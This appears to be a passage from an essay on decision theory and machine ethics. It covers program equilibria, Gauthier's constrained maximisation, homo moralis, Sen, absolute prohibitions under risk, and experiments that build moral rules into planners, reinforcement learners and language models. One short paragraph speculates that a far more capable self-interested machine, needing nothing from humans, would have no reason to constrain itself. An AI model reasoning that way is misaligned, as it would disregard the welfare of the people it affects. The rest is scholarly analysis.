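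One defence of PrudentBot uses the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, and the virus is an unconditional cooperator. Nobody thinks she owes it anything in return. The example shows that cooperating unconditionally is not enough to earn consideration. But the virus is a poor stand-in for a trusting person, because nobody can wrong a virus. PrudentBot would treat the two alike, since it checks only how its opponent plays, not whether exploiting the opponent would harm anyone who matters.

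No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Open code can also sustain unfair deals. Suppose that program A cooperates half the time if its opponent is exactly program B and otherwise always defects, while B always cooperates with A and defects against everything else. A's expected payoff is 4 and B's is 1.5. The player who submitted B would get at most 1 by submitting any other program, so this unequal arrangement is also a program equilibrium.

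Reading code removes two of the objections to Gauthier. An imitator cannot pass as an honest program, because its code would expose it, and a program that cannot rewrite itself will not abandon its commitment when the time comes to act. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs, unlike humans, can be fully transparent to one another. But a player must be certain that the code it has read is the code that will run, and Barasz and colleagues list perfectly reliable exchange of code among the artificial features of their model. They add that the proofs might take impossibly long to find. A language model's code consists mostly of billions of numbers from which nobody can yet prove much about its behaviour, so publishing them would not make the model transparent in the sense that FairBot requires.

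### Those with nothing to offer

Gauthier also proposed a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation. Suppose two potters could make 2 and 4 working alone, but 12 together. The first could reasonably claim at most 8, because the second could make 4 alone. For the same reason, the second could claim at most 10. Under the rule, each gives up the same fraction of the difference between the most they could claim and what they could make alone. Here that fraction is half, so the first gets 5 and the second gets 7, which is 3 more than each would make alone.

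The rule seems fair to both potters, but a third person who is too ill to add anything can claim at most 0, so she receives nothing. Gauthier did bar agents from improving their position by force before the bargaining begins, so they cannot rob someone and then negotiate from what they stole. This helps people who have something to trade but does little for those who can neither benefit nor harm others. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves out animals and some severely disabled people.

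Most would say that such people have an especially strong claim to protection. A defender of Gauthier could answer that others care about them and will insist on their protection as part of the bargain. That is often true, but it makes their safety depend on whether someone with bargaining power cares about them. The answer also relies on a concern for others that Gauthier's agents were not supposed to need.

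Humans would face the same difficulty with a machine that had become much more capable than they are. A self-interested machine might benefit from being a constrained maximiser towards people as long as it needed their labour, money or permission. If it needed none of these, and its preferences gave no weight to human welfare, it would have no reason under Gauthier's argument to constrain itself.

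## Can moral requirements be written into a utility function?

An engineer who does not want to rely on a machine's self-interest could write concern for people into its utility function. The axioms of decision theory do not specify what an agent wants, so a program that ranks outcomes by how many people survive can maximise expected utility as strictly as one that ranks them by its owner's profit.

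Economists often model honest or generous behaviour by defining an action's utility as the value of its material payoff plus a moral term. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) lists several such models. In Krupka and Weber's version, the moral term is how appropriate society considers the action, multiplied by how much the agent cares about social norms. In the paper's own proposal, the term depends instead on what the agent personally thinks is right. Suppose a man can get 400 more for his car by hiding a fault in the brakes. If honesty scores 1, hiding the fault scores 0, and he gives his own norms a weight of 600, he tells the buyer. He would hide the fault if doing so were worth 700.

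So large enough payoffs can outweigh a moral term of this kind. A utilitarian can accept that, since she thinks almost any act could be right if enough depended on it. People with other moral views object to this trade-off, or care about things that a sum of payoffs can't represent.

### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, studied a utility function that borrows an idea from Kant. Their model agent, *homo moralis*, weighs its own payoff against the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does:

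U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's move, y is the other player's move, and π gives the agent's payoff. The degree of morality, k, runs from 0 to 1. An agent with k = 0 is purely selfish, while an agent with k = 1, which Alger and Weibull call *homo kantiensis*, does whatever would be best if both players did it.

With the standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's utilities are as follows.

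| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3k |
| Defect | 5 − 4k | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 > 5 − 4k, which means k > 1/2, and against a defector when 3k > 1, which means k > 1/3.

An agent with k between 1/3 and 1/2 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the reverse of what Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. If k is 0.4, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3.4 and cooperating is worth 3, while cooperating with a defector is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. The moral part of the formula gives cooperation an advantage of 2k whatever the other player does. The selfish part gives defection an advantage of 2(1 − k) against a cooperator but only 1 − k against a defector, so for k in this range the moral advantage exceeds the selfish one only against a defector.

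When k is above 1/2, *homo moralis* cooperates with everyone, including those who exploit it. Yet Alger and Weibull found that natural selection can favour such agents. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, nobody knows anyone else's preferences, and preferences that earn higher payoffs spread. If all meetings are equally likely, selfish preferences prevail. But if agents tend to meet others of their own type, the stable value of k equals the strength of that tendency. In a longer working version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate this strength for several cases. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings, if they take their values from their parents. For business partners who learned their values at school, it is the probability that a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate.

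Gauthier's agents prosper only if others can tell what they are like, whereas *homo moralis* can prosper without this. The result explains how such preferences might arise, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to adopt them. With a machine, engineers can choose k themselves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model on choices that follow the formula.

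*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) applies the idea to larger groups. The agent imagines that each of the others independently switches to her action with probability k. Suppose 100 households share a pond, which will die if more than 30 of them pour paint thinner down the drain. At present nobody does. Taking a tin to the depot reduces a household's payoff by 2, and losing the pond would reduce each household's payoff by 50. An altruist who knows her one tin will do no damage has no reason to make the trip. A *homo moralis* with k at 0.5 imagines about half of her neighbours copying her, which would kill the pond, so she goes to the depot. With k at 0.1, she imagines only about ten copying her and pours the thinner down the drain.

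Altruism and a dislike of inequality depend only on what people actually receive, and Alger and Weibull (2016) stress in *Morality* that *Homo moralis* differs from both. *Homo moralis* considers what would happen in an imaginary world, as Kant's borrower must.

However, the imaginary world contains only payoffs. Kant asked whether an agent could will that everyone act on her maxim, while *homo kantiensis* asks which behaviour would give the players the highest payoffs if they all adopted it. Two firms with k at 1 would agree to overcharge their customers, because the customers are not players in the game. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) raises a related problem. If the payoffs are sums of money, the model covers only monetary outcomes and cannot explain several regularities in how people behave in experiments. If the payoffs are something else, someone has to specify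 them, which is a large part of what a moral theory is meant to do.

When *homo moralis* can choose at random, its preferences generally violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It imagines the other player randomising with the same probabilities, not necessarily making the same move, so the value of a random choice is not the average of the values of the moves. Suppose k is 0.4 and the other player cooperates with a probability of 3/7. Always defecting is then worth about 2.03 to the agent, and always cooperating about 1.97, but cooperating with a probability of 3/7 is worth 2.10. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble to both of its possible outcomes. Alger and Weibull deny that this makes *homo moralis* irrational, because it still has a continuous utility function over pairs of strategies, although that function does not satisfy independence.

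### Acting against one's own preference

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) attacked the habit of treating every choice as a sign of what is best for the chooser. He described how economists can make anybody look self-interested by definition. If you choose x over y, they say you have revealed a preference for x and give x the higher utility. As long as your choices are consistent, you will then seem to maximise your own utility, even if you are what Sen calls a "raving altruist".

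Sen separated sympathy from commitment. If someone feels sick on hearing that the police are torturing prisoners, she has sympathy, and helping the prisoners will also relieve her. If knowing about the torture makes her no worse off, but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, she has a commitment. Peacock (2019) notes in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that commitment is the bigger threat to the orthodox theory. Sympathy only adds other people's welfare to the things that affect one's own, whereas a committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

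In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says that he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small one. The first boy wanted the large apple, but he would have taken the small one out of politeness. The reply would be fair if his reason were instead that he enjoyed seeing his friend eat well.

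A decision theorist can answer that the utility function represents whatever governs the boy's choices, including politeness. This seems right as far as the axioms go. If he reliably chooses politeness over a bigger apple, a utility function with a moral term will predict what he does. But his utility then no longer measures how well off he is. Anyone who adds up people's utilities to measure how well a society is doing, or who thinks that frustrating an agent's preferences harms it, needs to know which kind of preference those utilities represent.

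### The last apple in the bowl

Good manners can also make a choice depend on what else is on offer. A dinner guest who finds one apple left in the bowl takes nothing, because she doesn't want to deprive the others. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her first choice requires taking nothing to have a higher utility than taking an apple, but her second requires the reverse, so no single assignment of utilities to these two options can explain both choices.

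Her preferences break an assumption behind all four axioms, that one ranking of the options holds no matter which are available, though they do not break any of the axioms directly.

We can restore consistency by describing the guest's options more fully. "Taking the last apple" differs from "taking one of two apples", and she may well rank taking no apple above the first and below the second. But the same method can make any pair of choices consistent. A man who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday can say that he prefers tea-on-Monday and coffee-on-Tuesday. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That would allow the guest's distinction and rule out an arbitrary one about weekdays. Someone then has to judge which differences are worth caring about before using the axioms to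 test anyone's choices.

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice, and that a suitably general theory of maximising can allow for this. Sen did not conclude that the guest fails to maximise.

The same article points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. A relief agency may be unable to say whether repairing a school is better than repairing a clinic. It need not think them equally good, since a slightly better roof for the school might not settle the question. Its preferences are then incomplete. On Sen's account it can still maximise, because it need only pick an option that no other option beats. But it must be careful when making several choices in a row. If it swaps the clinic project for the school, and then the school for a slightly worse clinic project,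 it ends up with something it ranks below what it started with.

### Absolute prohibitions and risk

Suppose a rule forbids a program to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. Finishing a useful job has a utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. Continuity requires some nonzero chance of killing someone at which the program is indifferent between trying to finish the job and doing nothing. If the rule is absolute, no such chance exists, because the program tries to finish the job only when the chance of killing someone is exactly zero.

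No finite penalty can reproduce this. With a penalty of 1,000,000 for a killing, the program accepts about a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone. An infinite penalty also fails, because a 1% chance and a 99% chance of killing someone would both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the program could not rank one as worse than the other.

The program could instead keep two scores, one for the chance of killing anyone and one for everything else. It would minimise the first and use the second only to break ties. Such an agent can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates only continuity. But almost everything people do carries a tiny risk to somebody. A delivery program with two scores would take any detour, however long, that lowered the risk by one in a billion, and it might make no deliveries at all.

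Most people who believe in absolute prohibitions therefore allow some risk. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that this creates problems. They imagined a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander who can save them only by shooting him. Shooting the skier is permissible if he is trying to kill the ten but absolutely prohibited if he is innocent, and the bystander isn't sure which is true.

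Suppose the rule allows the bystander to shoot a skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 5%. Two skiers on two slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows each shot taken separately, but the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. If the limit applies to the two shots together, the bystander may shoot either skier but not both.

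If he applies the limit to each act separately, he is allowed to shoot forty such skiers in a row, with about an 80% chance of killing at least one innocent person. If he keeps a running total instead, after the first shot he would have to let the second group die, although the evidence against the second skier is just as strong as the evidence against the first.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that a prohibition on killing protects people individually, so there is no reason to add the risks to different people. The first skier has no complaint about the second shot. This is a good answer to the original case, but it helps less if both risks fall on the same person. For example, if a factory releases a gas twice, each time with a 4% chance of killing the one man next door, someone still has to decide whether the releases count as one act or two.

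A finite penalty avoids the puzzle, because expected losses add up just as expected gains do. If each rescue is worth 10 and the bystander stops shooting when the chance that his target is innocent reaches 5%, his penalty for killing an innocent person must be 10 / 0.05 = 200. Two shots at 4% are then twice as good as one. But a finite penalty doesn't prohibit killing innocent people, since he would shoot someone he knew to be innocent to save more than 20 others.

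The 5% limit violates continuity because the verdict changes abruptly at the limit. It also violates independence. Suppose a program prefers a rescue with a 4% risk of killing an innocent person to doing nothing, which carries no such risk. A coin flip between the rescue and a third plan with an 8% risk has an overall risk of 6%, while a coin flip between doing nothing and the third plan has an overall risk of 4%. Only the second is within the limit, so the program's preference reverses.

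### The value of a fair chance

When *homo moralis* shares money, its reasoning resembles an older argument in ethics. Alger and Weibull consider two people, one of whom will be randomly assigned 11 units and the other 1. Each must choose how much to give away if she turns out to be rich. With logarithmic utility, where each extra unit matters less the more one has, an agent with k at 0.5 gives 3 and one with k at 1 gives 5, which leaves both people with 6. She gives because a rule of sharing is good insurance for someone who does not yet know which position she will occupy, not because she dislikes inequality.

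The economist John Harsanyi similarly suggested that a moral judgement is the preference a person would have if she were equally likely to be anyone. In 1955 he also proved a theorem that seems to support utilitarianism. Suppose that each person's preferences and an impartial judge's moral preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that the judge is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is. Then the judge's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Making the weights equal requires a further assumption of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

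The economist Peter Diamond objected to the theorem in 1967. In the clinic example, the booking agent has one appointment and two equally ill patients, Anna and Ben. The appointment is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. The agent can give it to Anna, for a total of 1, or toss a coin, which gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, also for a total of 1. On Harsanyi's theory the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

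This preference conflicts with independence. The agent is indifferent between Anna getting the appointment and Ben getting it, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each outcome is mixed with a 50% chance that Anna gets it. The first mixture gives Anna the appointment for certain, and the second is the coin toss, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Diamond was willing to accept the axiom for each person's own preferences but saw no reason why moral preferences should satisfy it.

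A defender of Harsanyi can describe the outcomes more fully, as with the last apple. Ben missing out after a fair toss is a different outcome from his missing out because the agent never considered him. If unfairness makes an outcome worse, the toss leads to better outcomes, and preferring it doesn't violate independence. This redescription is much more natural than the one about weekdays, and Broome defended something like it.

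But an agent that values fair chances cannot look only ahead. In Mark Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. The coin favours Abigail, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to simply giving Abigail the treat. She tells him that he has had his chance. A booking agent that ignored the past could not give that answer and would keep tossing. It has to remember the toss, and its designers have to include that history in what it values.

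Fairness also lowers the expected benefit when one patient would benefit slightly more than the other. If the appointment is worth 1.05 to Anna and 1 to Ben, tossing a coin yields 0.025 less on average than giving it to Anna. Many people would still toss the coin, but hardly anyone would if the appointment were worth 20 to Anna. The value of a fair chance therefore seems to be limited, and a finite term for unfairness could represent it.

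### Restating a rule as a ranking

Describing options more fully works so often that some philosophers have made it a general method, called consequentialising. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore argue that one can restate any plausible moral theory as an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked outcome available. To do so, one identifies what matters according to the theory, counts it as part of the outcome, and ranks outcomes so that the acts the theory permits lead to the highest-ranked ones. If promises matter, for example, the outcome includes the fact that the agent broke one.

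To represent moral constraints, a utility function must also take into account who performs an act. Suppose a program must never lie, even to prevent lies by other programs, and it could prevent two lies by telling one. If every lie counts as −1, lying scores −1 and telling the truth scores −2, so the program lies. If the program's own lies count as −10 and other programs' lies as −1, lying scores −10 and telling the truth scores −2, so the program tells the truth.

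Now suppose that by lying today the program can prevent itself from telling three lies tomorrow. Lying scores −10 and honesty scores −30, so it lies again. To make it keep to the rule, the utility function must penalize a lie today more than a later one. If a lie today scores −10 and a lie on any other day scores −1, honesty scores −3 and the program is honest. But tomorrow, the −10 penalty will apply to that day's lies. Suppose a lie tomorrow would prevent two the day after. Today the program ranks that lie above honesty, −1 against −2, but tomorrow it will rank the lie below honesty, −10 against −2. Because it disagrees with its later self, it would have a reason today to arrange to lie tomorrow, if it could do so without lying.

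Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that not every moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. One of his limits is that a consequentialist ranking must be the same for all agents, which excludes the rankings that Dreier and Portmore use for constraints. This disagreement is partly about what to call consequentialism. His other two limits are harder to avoid.

Some theories hold that an agent can face a dilemma in which everything it could do is wrong. Any ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top, so it always permits something.

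A theory's verdict on two options may also depend on what else is available. In an example Joe Horton described in 2017, two children are about to be crushed, and you can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and admirable to save both. But it seems wrong to save only one, since saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. So doing nothing must rank above saving one child. If saving both is no longer possible, saving one becomes admirable, although the ranking still puts it below doing nothing.

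Treating "saving one when you could have saved both" as a separate outcome would give the right verdicts. Portmore's claim is about which acts a theory permits, and it is hard to refute on that point if outcomes can be described in any way. But a utility function in the decision theorist's sense requires much more than a ranking of outcomes. The absolute prohibition on killing fits easily into a ranking when the outcome of each act is known, but it violates continuity as soon as there is risk.

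### Does anything get lost?

A utility function can rank actions as a moral rule would without capturing the reason for the rule. A program that counts its own lies as −10 and other programs' lies as −1 scores 9 points higher if it gets another program to lie on its behalf than if it lies itself. A person who is honest because lying wrongs the listener would see no gain in this, since the listener is deceived just as badly. The program's engineer can add a penalty for arranging lies, and then perhaps one for failing to correct a useful misunderstanding. But to write these penalties she needs to know why lying is wrong, and the original scores don't include that reason.

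Portmore can reply that a ranking need not replace the reasons for a rule, since an agent might rank its own lies low precisely because they wrong people. That is possible, and a human who thought this way would handle new cases well. But a program that has only the numbers does not contain the rule's purpose, which only the engineer knows.

The other worry is that "rational" stops meaning anything if every pattern of choice maximises some ranking. Sen complained that economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour. But he agreed with the economist Paul Samuelson that the theory isn't strictly meaningless, because it requires consistency and people's choices could be inconsistent. How much the consistency requirement rules out depends on how freely one may describe the options. If there are no limits, even the man who switches between tea and coffee counts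 as rational. A limit like Broome's makes some choices irrational, but it relies on a view about which differences between options matter.

A philosopher can redescribe a choice after seeing it, but the designer of an expected-utility program must decide beforehand what the program will record about each outcome. If it records only who gets the appointment, it cannot take into account whether there was a fair toss. Once the designer has fixed the description, the axioms do exclude some moral views, as the table shows.

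| Moral view | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, altruism, or honesty with a finite weight | Nothing |
| *Homo moralis*, choosing between definite acts | Nothing |
| *Homo moralis*, able to choose at random | Independence |
| Fair chances matter in themselves | Independence |
| Absolute prohibition | Continuity |
| Prohibition above a fixed level of risk | Continuity and independence |
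| Some values cannot be compared | Completeness |
| You may save nobody or both children, but not just one | Transitivity, if permission to do either of two acts means that they rank equally |
| Manners that depend on what else is on offer | A single ranking for every set of options |
| Constraints on one's own acts, with a finite weight | A single ranking for every agent and every day |

People who hold the views in the lower rows are not necessarily irrational. Continuity and independence are the least secure of the axioms, and someone could reasonably give up either one before giving up the belief that murder is always wrong. But a program that maximises expected utility can only approximate this belief by assigning murder a penalty, which a large enough benefit will outweigh. An engineer who wants the rule to hold without exception can remove forbidden acts from the program's options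 before it maximises, but she will still have to decide how much risk of killing someone makes an act forbidden.

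## How have agents been built to weigh moral rules against their goals?

Engineers have built morality into agents' choices by limiting the plans they may consider, changing the rewards they learn from, and training them on choices that an ethical theory recommends. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 machines with some ethical theory in their design in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They describe an older division between top-down designs, which start from a theory, bottom-up designs, which learn, and hybrids. Most of the agents below are hybrids, because the designer chooses the theory and the agent learns how to act on it.

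### Limits on what an agent may plan

In 2021 Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein published *Ethically compliant sequential decision making*, which later work such as *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) still cites. Their design keeps the agent's task separate from its morality. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet, as follows:

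1. The designer describes the task, which gives every policy a value.
2. She also writes a moral principle that allows some policies and rules out the rest.
3. The agent picks the allowed policy with the highest value.
4. The difference between that value and the value of the best policy overall is what the principle costs the task.

Suppose a hospital cart carries blood samples to a laboratory. The route through a ward where patients are asleep has a value of 90, the route past the ward 82, and the route around the building 60. If the principle forbids waking patients, the cart goes past the ward and gives up 8 in value. It would still go past the ward if the route through it were worth 9,000, whereas a large enough value would outweigh any finite penalty for waking patients.

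*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) uses a similar idea, a list of states that a moral theory forbids. No benefit can outweigh a forbidden state when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, an action is permissible only if every possible outcome is acceptable by a standard that the theory must supply.

A strict principle may rule out every action open to the agent. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a "deontic filter", which ranks moral principles, applies the highest one that fits the situation, and passes on only the actions that this principle favours. The paper notes that some principles lead to true dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. The cart would have no permitted route if every route to the laboratory went through a ward. The designer could let it stand still, but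 her principle would then rank a night's sleep above any blood test.

Mistakes in the principle are dangerous because nothing else in the design makes up for them. If the designer lists the maternity ward but forgets intensive care, the cart will go through intensive care whenever that is quicker, because the value of the task doesn't account for patients.

It is also hard to see the cart as acting for a moral reason. It would plan in the same way if the principle forbade corridors with green doors. The designer cares about sleeping patients, and the cart only acts in line with that concern. Yet Tolmeijer and colleagues, summarising Moor, define an explicit ethical agent as one whose programming or reasoning directly contains normative premises. The cart might meet that standard, which suggests that the standard is low.

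### When an instruction conflicts with another duty

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies agents that are given both orders and rules. In its scenario, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch one of five victims on a 20-by-20 grid. The shortest route may cross hazard zones, which a rule forbids the vehicle to enter, and the vehicle may come across other victims on the way. It can carry two people and cannot pick anyone up after 45 time units.

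The five agents have the same planner but differ in when they may change the plan:

- The amoral agent follows its instruction and ignores both hazards and other victims.
- The utilitarian agent stops for a nearby victim if doing so raises a score. The score adds 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, along with time and exposure to hazards.
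- The deontic agent follows its instruction but keeps out of hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent stops for other victims and applies the rule about hazards.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but stops only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and at most once per mission.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on the same 1,000 maps. In one version of the experiment, crossing a hazard zone broke the rule but took no extra time.

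| Agent | Share of assigned victims rescued |
|---|---|
| Amoral | 1.000 |
| Deontic | 0.811 |
| Dutiful | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian | 0.633 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 0.507 |

The loss caused by the rule is the difference between the amoral and deontic agents' results, as in the design by Svegliato and his colleagues. In one version, the hazards did no harm, so the rule protected nobody, yet it caused the deontic agent to leave 189 assigned victims unrescued. In the other version, entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one, and the amoral agent's share of victims rescued fell to 0.726, while the deontic agent's was 0.813. The agent could not tell whether it was in the version where the rule did harm or the one where it helped.

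The utilitarian agent did badly partly because it only compares its score now with its score just after picking up the extra victim. Suppose the vehicle was sent to fetch John, and Sheila is four cells away. Picking Sheila up adds 50 and takes 4 units of time, so the vehicle detours to get her. If John dies ten steps later because of the delay, the loss of 100 comes too late to affect the comparison. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would have counted John's death, so the experiment is weak evidence against utilitarianism. It is better evidence for what Kanwal and colleagues say about moral depth.

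Checking the assigned victim's deadline corrects much of this. In the version without a time cost, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 people per mission and the utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.36. Neither entered a hazard zone.

The dutiful agent ranks the rule about hazards above its instruction, but it ranks its instruction above the lives of everyone except the person it was sent to fetch. It would drive past two dying people if stopping would make it late for that person. If the user had named the wrong person by mistake, the agent would have no way to object.

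The dutiful agent responds to more facts than the hospital cart does. It might stop for Sheila if she were nearer or if John's deadline were later, and these facts matter morally. But designers chose the facts and their weights, and the agent can't consider any other facts. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave open whether such an agent has genuine intentions or only states that work like intentions.

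### Morality as a reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on moral theories in place of a game's payoffs. Two agents played each other 10,000 times, and each round went as follows:

1. Each agent saw what both had done in the previous round.
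2. It cooperated or defected, at first at random and later more and more according to what it had learned.
3. It received its own kind of reward.
4. It adjusted its estimate of how good that move was in that situation, including the rewards it could expect afterwards.

In this study's prisoner's dilemma, a player received 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. The table shows the rewards based on these payoffs.

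| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rule-based | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed (half equality, half kindness) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The rule-based agent loses 5 if it defects against a player that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Tennant and colleagues call this agent deontological and present the equality, kindness and mixed agents as simple forms of virtue ethics.

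The utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed agents always ended up cooperating with one another. The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone, and exploited these four in all 100 runs. The four could see the selfish agent's last move and could have learned to defect in return, as Tit for Tat does, but their rewards gave them no reason to. For example, against a defector, the utilitarian agent gets 5 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, because its reward counts both players' payoffs equally.

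Against a player that always defects, the rule-based agent gets a reward of 0 whatever it does. Its estimates for cooperating and defecting after a defection both start at 0, so they stay equal. Reward therefore can't be why it kept cooperating, and the result may depend on how the program breaks ties. A slightly different program might have defected while following the same rule.

The equality agent defected against the selfish one, avoiding exploitation. But two equality agents defected against each other in half the runs, and the equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attributed the exploitation to incomplete learning, and longer training slowly moved the agent towards full cooperation. Its reward is still a poor guide, because it is highest even when both players do equally badly. In these runs, the agents with other moral rewards produced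 more equality than the equality agent did.

Exploitation was less common in the two other games. In the volunteer's dilemma, another name for Chicken, the selfish agent achieved mutual cooperation with those four agents in over 40% of runs, but exploited them in most of the rest. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare. Hunting the stag together gives each a reward of 5, and leaving a partner to hunt it alone gives 4, so even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate if it expects its partner to. In this game, the selfish agent cooperated with the four in over 55% of runs. How well a moral reward works therefore depends on the game and on the other agents, and a designer may not know either in advance.

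These agents are too simple to act for moral reasons. Each agent faces four possible situations and has two moves, so everything it learns fits into eight numbers. Even the utilitarian agent's numbers are only estimates of its future reward, and none of them stands for the other player's welfare. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the agents represent ethical theories in a very simplified form.

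### From games to dilemmas in words

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and others used utilitarian and deontological rewards to train language models that play games. An and Du report in *MoralReason* (2026) that this training carried over to similar games, but they think the games were too alike to show that the models had learned a general principle.

An and Du therefore used dilemmas written in ordinary language, each with two options, about which human judges had disagreed. In one of them, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Training had three stages:

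1. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an option each time. These choices became the correct answers for each theory.
2. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned from some of these examples to write out its reasoning before it answered.
3. It then practised on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. It got 3 points for the target theory's option, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It also got 0.3 for each word on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

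An and Du trained a separate copy for each theory and tested each copy on 50 other dilemmas, with a prompt that named no theory. They scored how closely the copy's choices matched each of the three theories, then rescaled the scores to add up to 1.

The model initially scored 0.586 for virtue ethics and 0.207 for each of the others. Training raised the utilitarian score to 0.964 and the deontological score to 0.657. The virtue score only fell, perhaps because the model already leaned that way. These scores are somewhat inflated, since An and Du picked each copy's best score during training on the same 50 dilemmas. Because the scores are rescaled, 0.964 doesn't mean the model gave the utilitarian answer 96.4% of the time.

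The training seems to have changed how the model answers new dilemmas. It is less clear that the model learned utilitarianism, because Claude supplied the answers that were counted as correct. One of those answers was that a utilitarian would kill the wounded soldier. Many utilitarians would disagree, since armies that kill the wounded give their enemies good reason never to surrender. If Claude's answers are wrong about what utilitarianism implies, the model was trained on those errors and the test counted them as correct.

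Awarding points for vocabulary makes the model's reasons harder to judge. An and Du capped these points so that utilitarian language can't make up for a wrong choice. The right option with no keywords scores 3, while the wrong option with plenty scores 1. But an answer with the right option and seven listed words earns the full 5 points even if the reasoning makes no sense, so a model could pick the option first and add the words afterwards. The clinic's test with altered letters would help here, since both the reasoning and the choice should change if the enemy's wounds were permanent.

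### Preferences trained from a formula

Lu and colleagues calculated the correct answers from a formula instead of asking another model. They made two versions of GPT-4o, one intended to care only about its own payoff and the other to follow *homo moralis*, giving equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would get if everyone acted as it did. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is several generations old, so the results are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to current models.

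They produced the training data in four steps:

1. They drew random payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing.
2. They assumed that the opponent would cooperate as often as people in an earlier experiment had expected others to, which was 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after the other had cooperated and 11% after the other had defected.
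3. They calculated the best strategy under the formula, and wrote out the calculation with a short explanation.
4. They trained each version on 400 such examples. In most of them, an altruist or someone who disliked inequality would have answered differently.

Simply telling GPT-4o to be self-interested had not worked, because it still repaid cooperation every time. The next table shows how often people and the models cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs.

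| | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Self-interested version | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| *Homo moralis* version | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Training clearly changed what the models did when they moved second. The *homo moralis* version also followed its formula in a game where a merely friendly agent would have cooperated. In that game, each player got 45 from mutual cooperation, 90 from exploiting a cooperator, and 10 from being exploited. Players were equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50. This is more than 45, so the formula favors exploiting a first player who cooperates. The *homo moralis* version repaid cooperation only 32% of the time in this game, compared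 with 100% in the other five.

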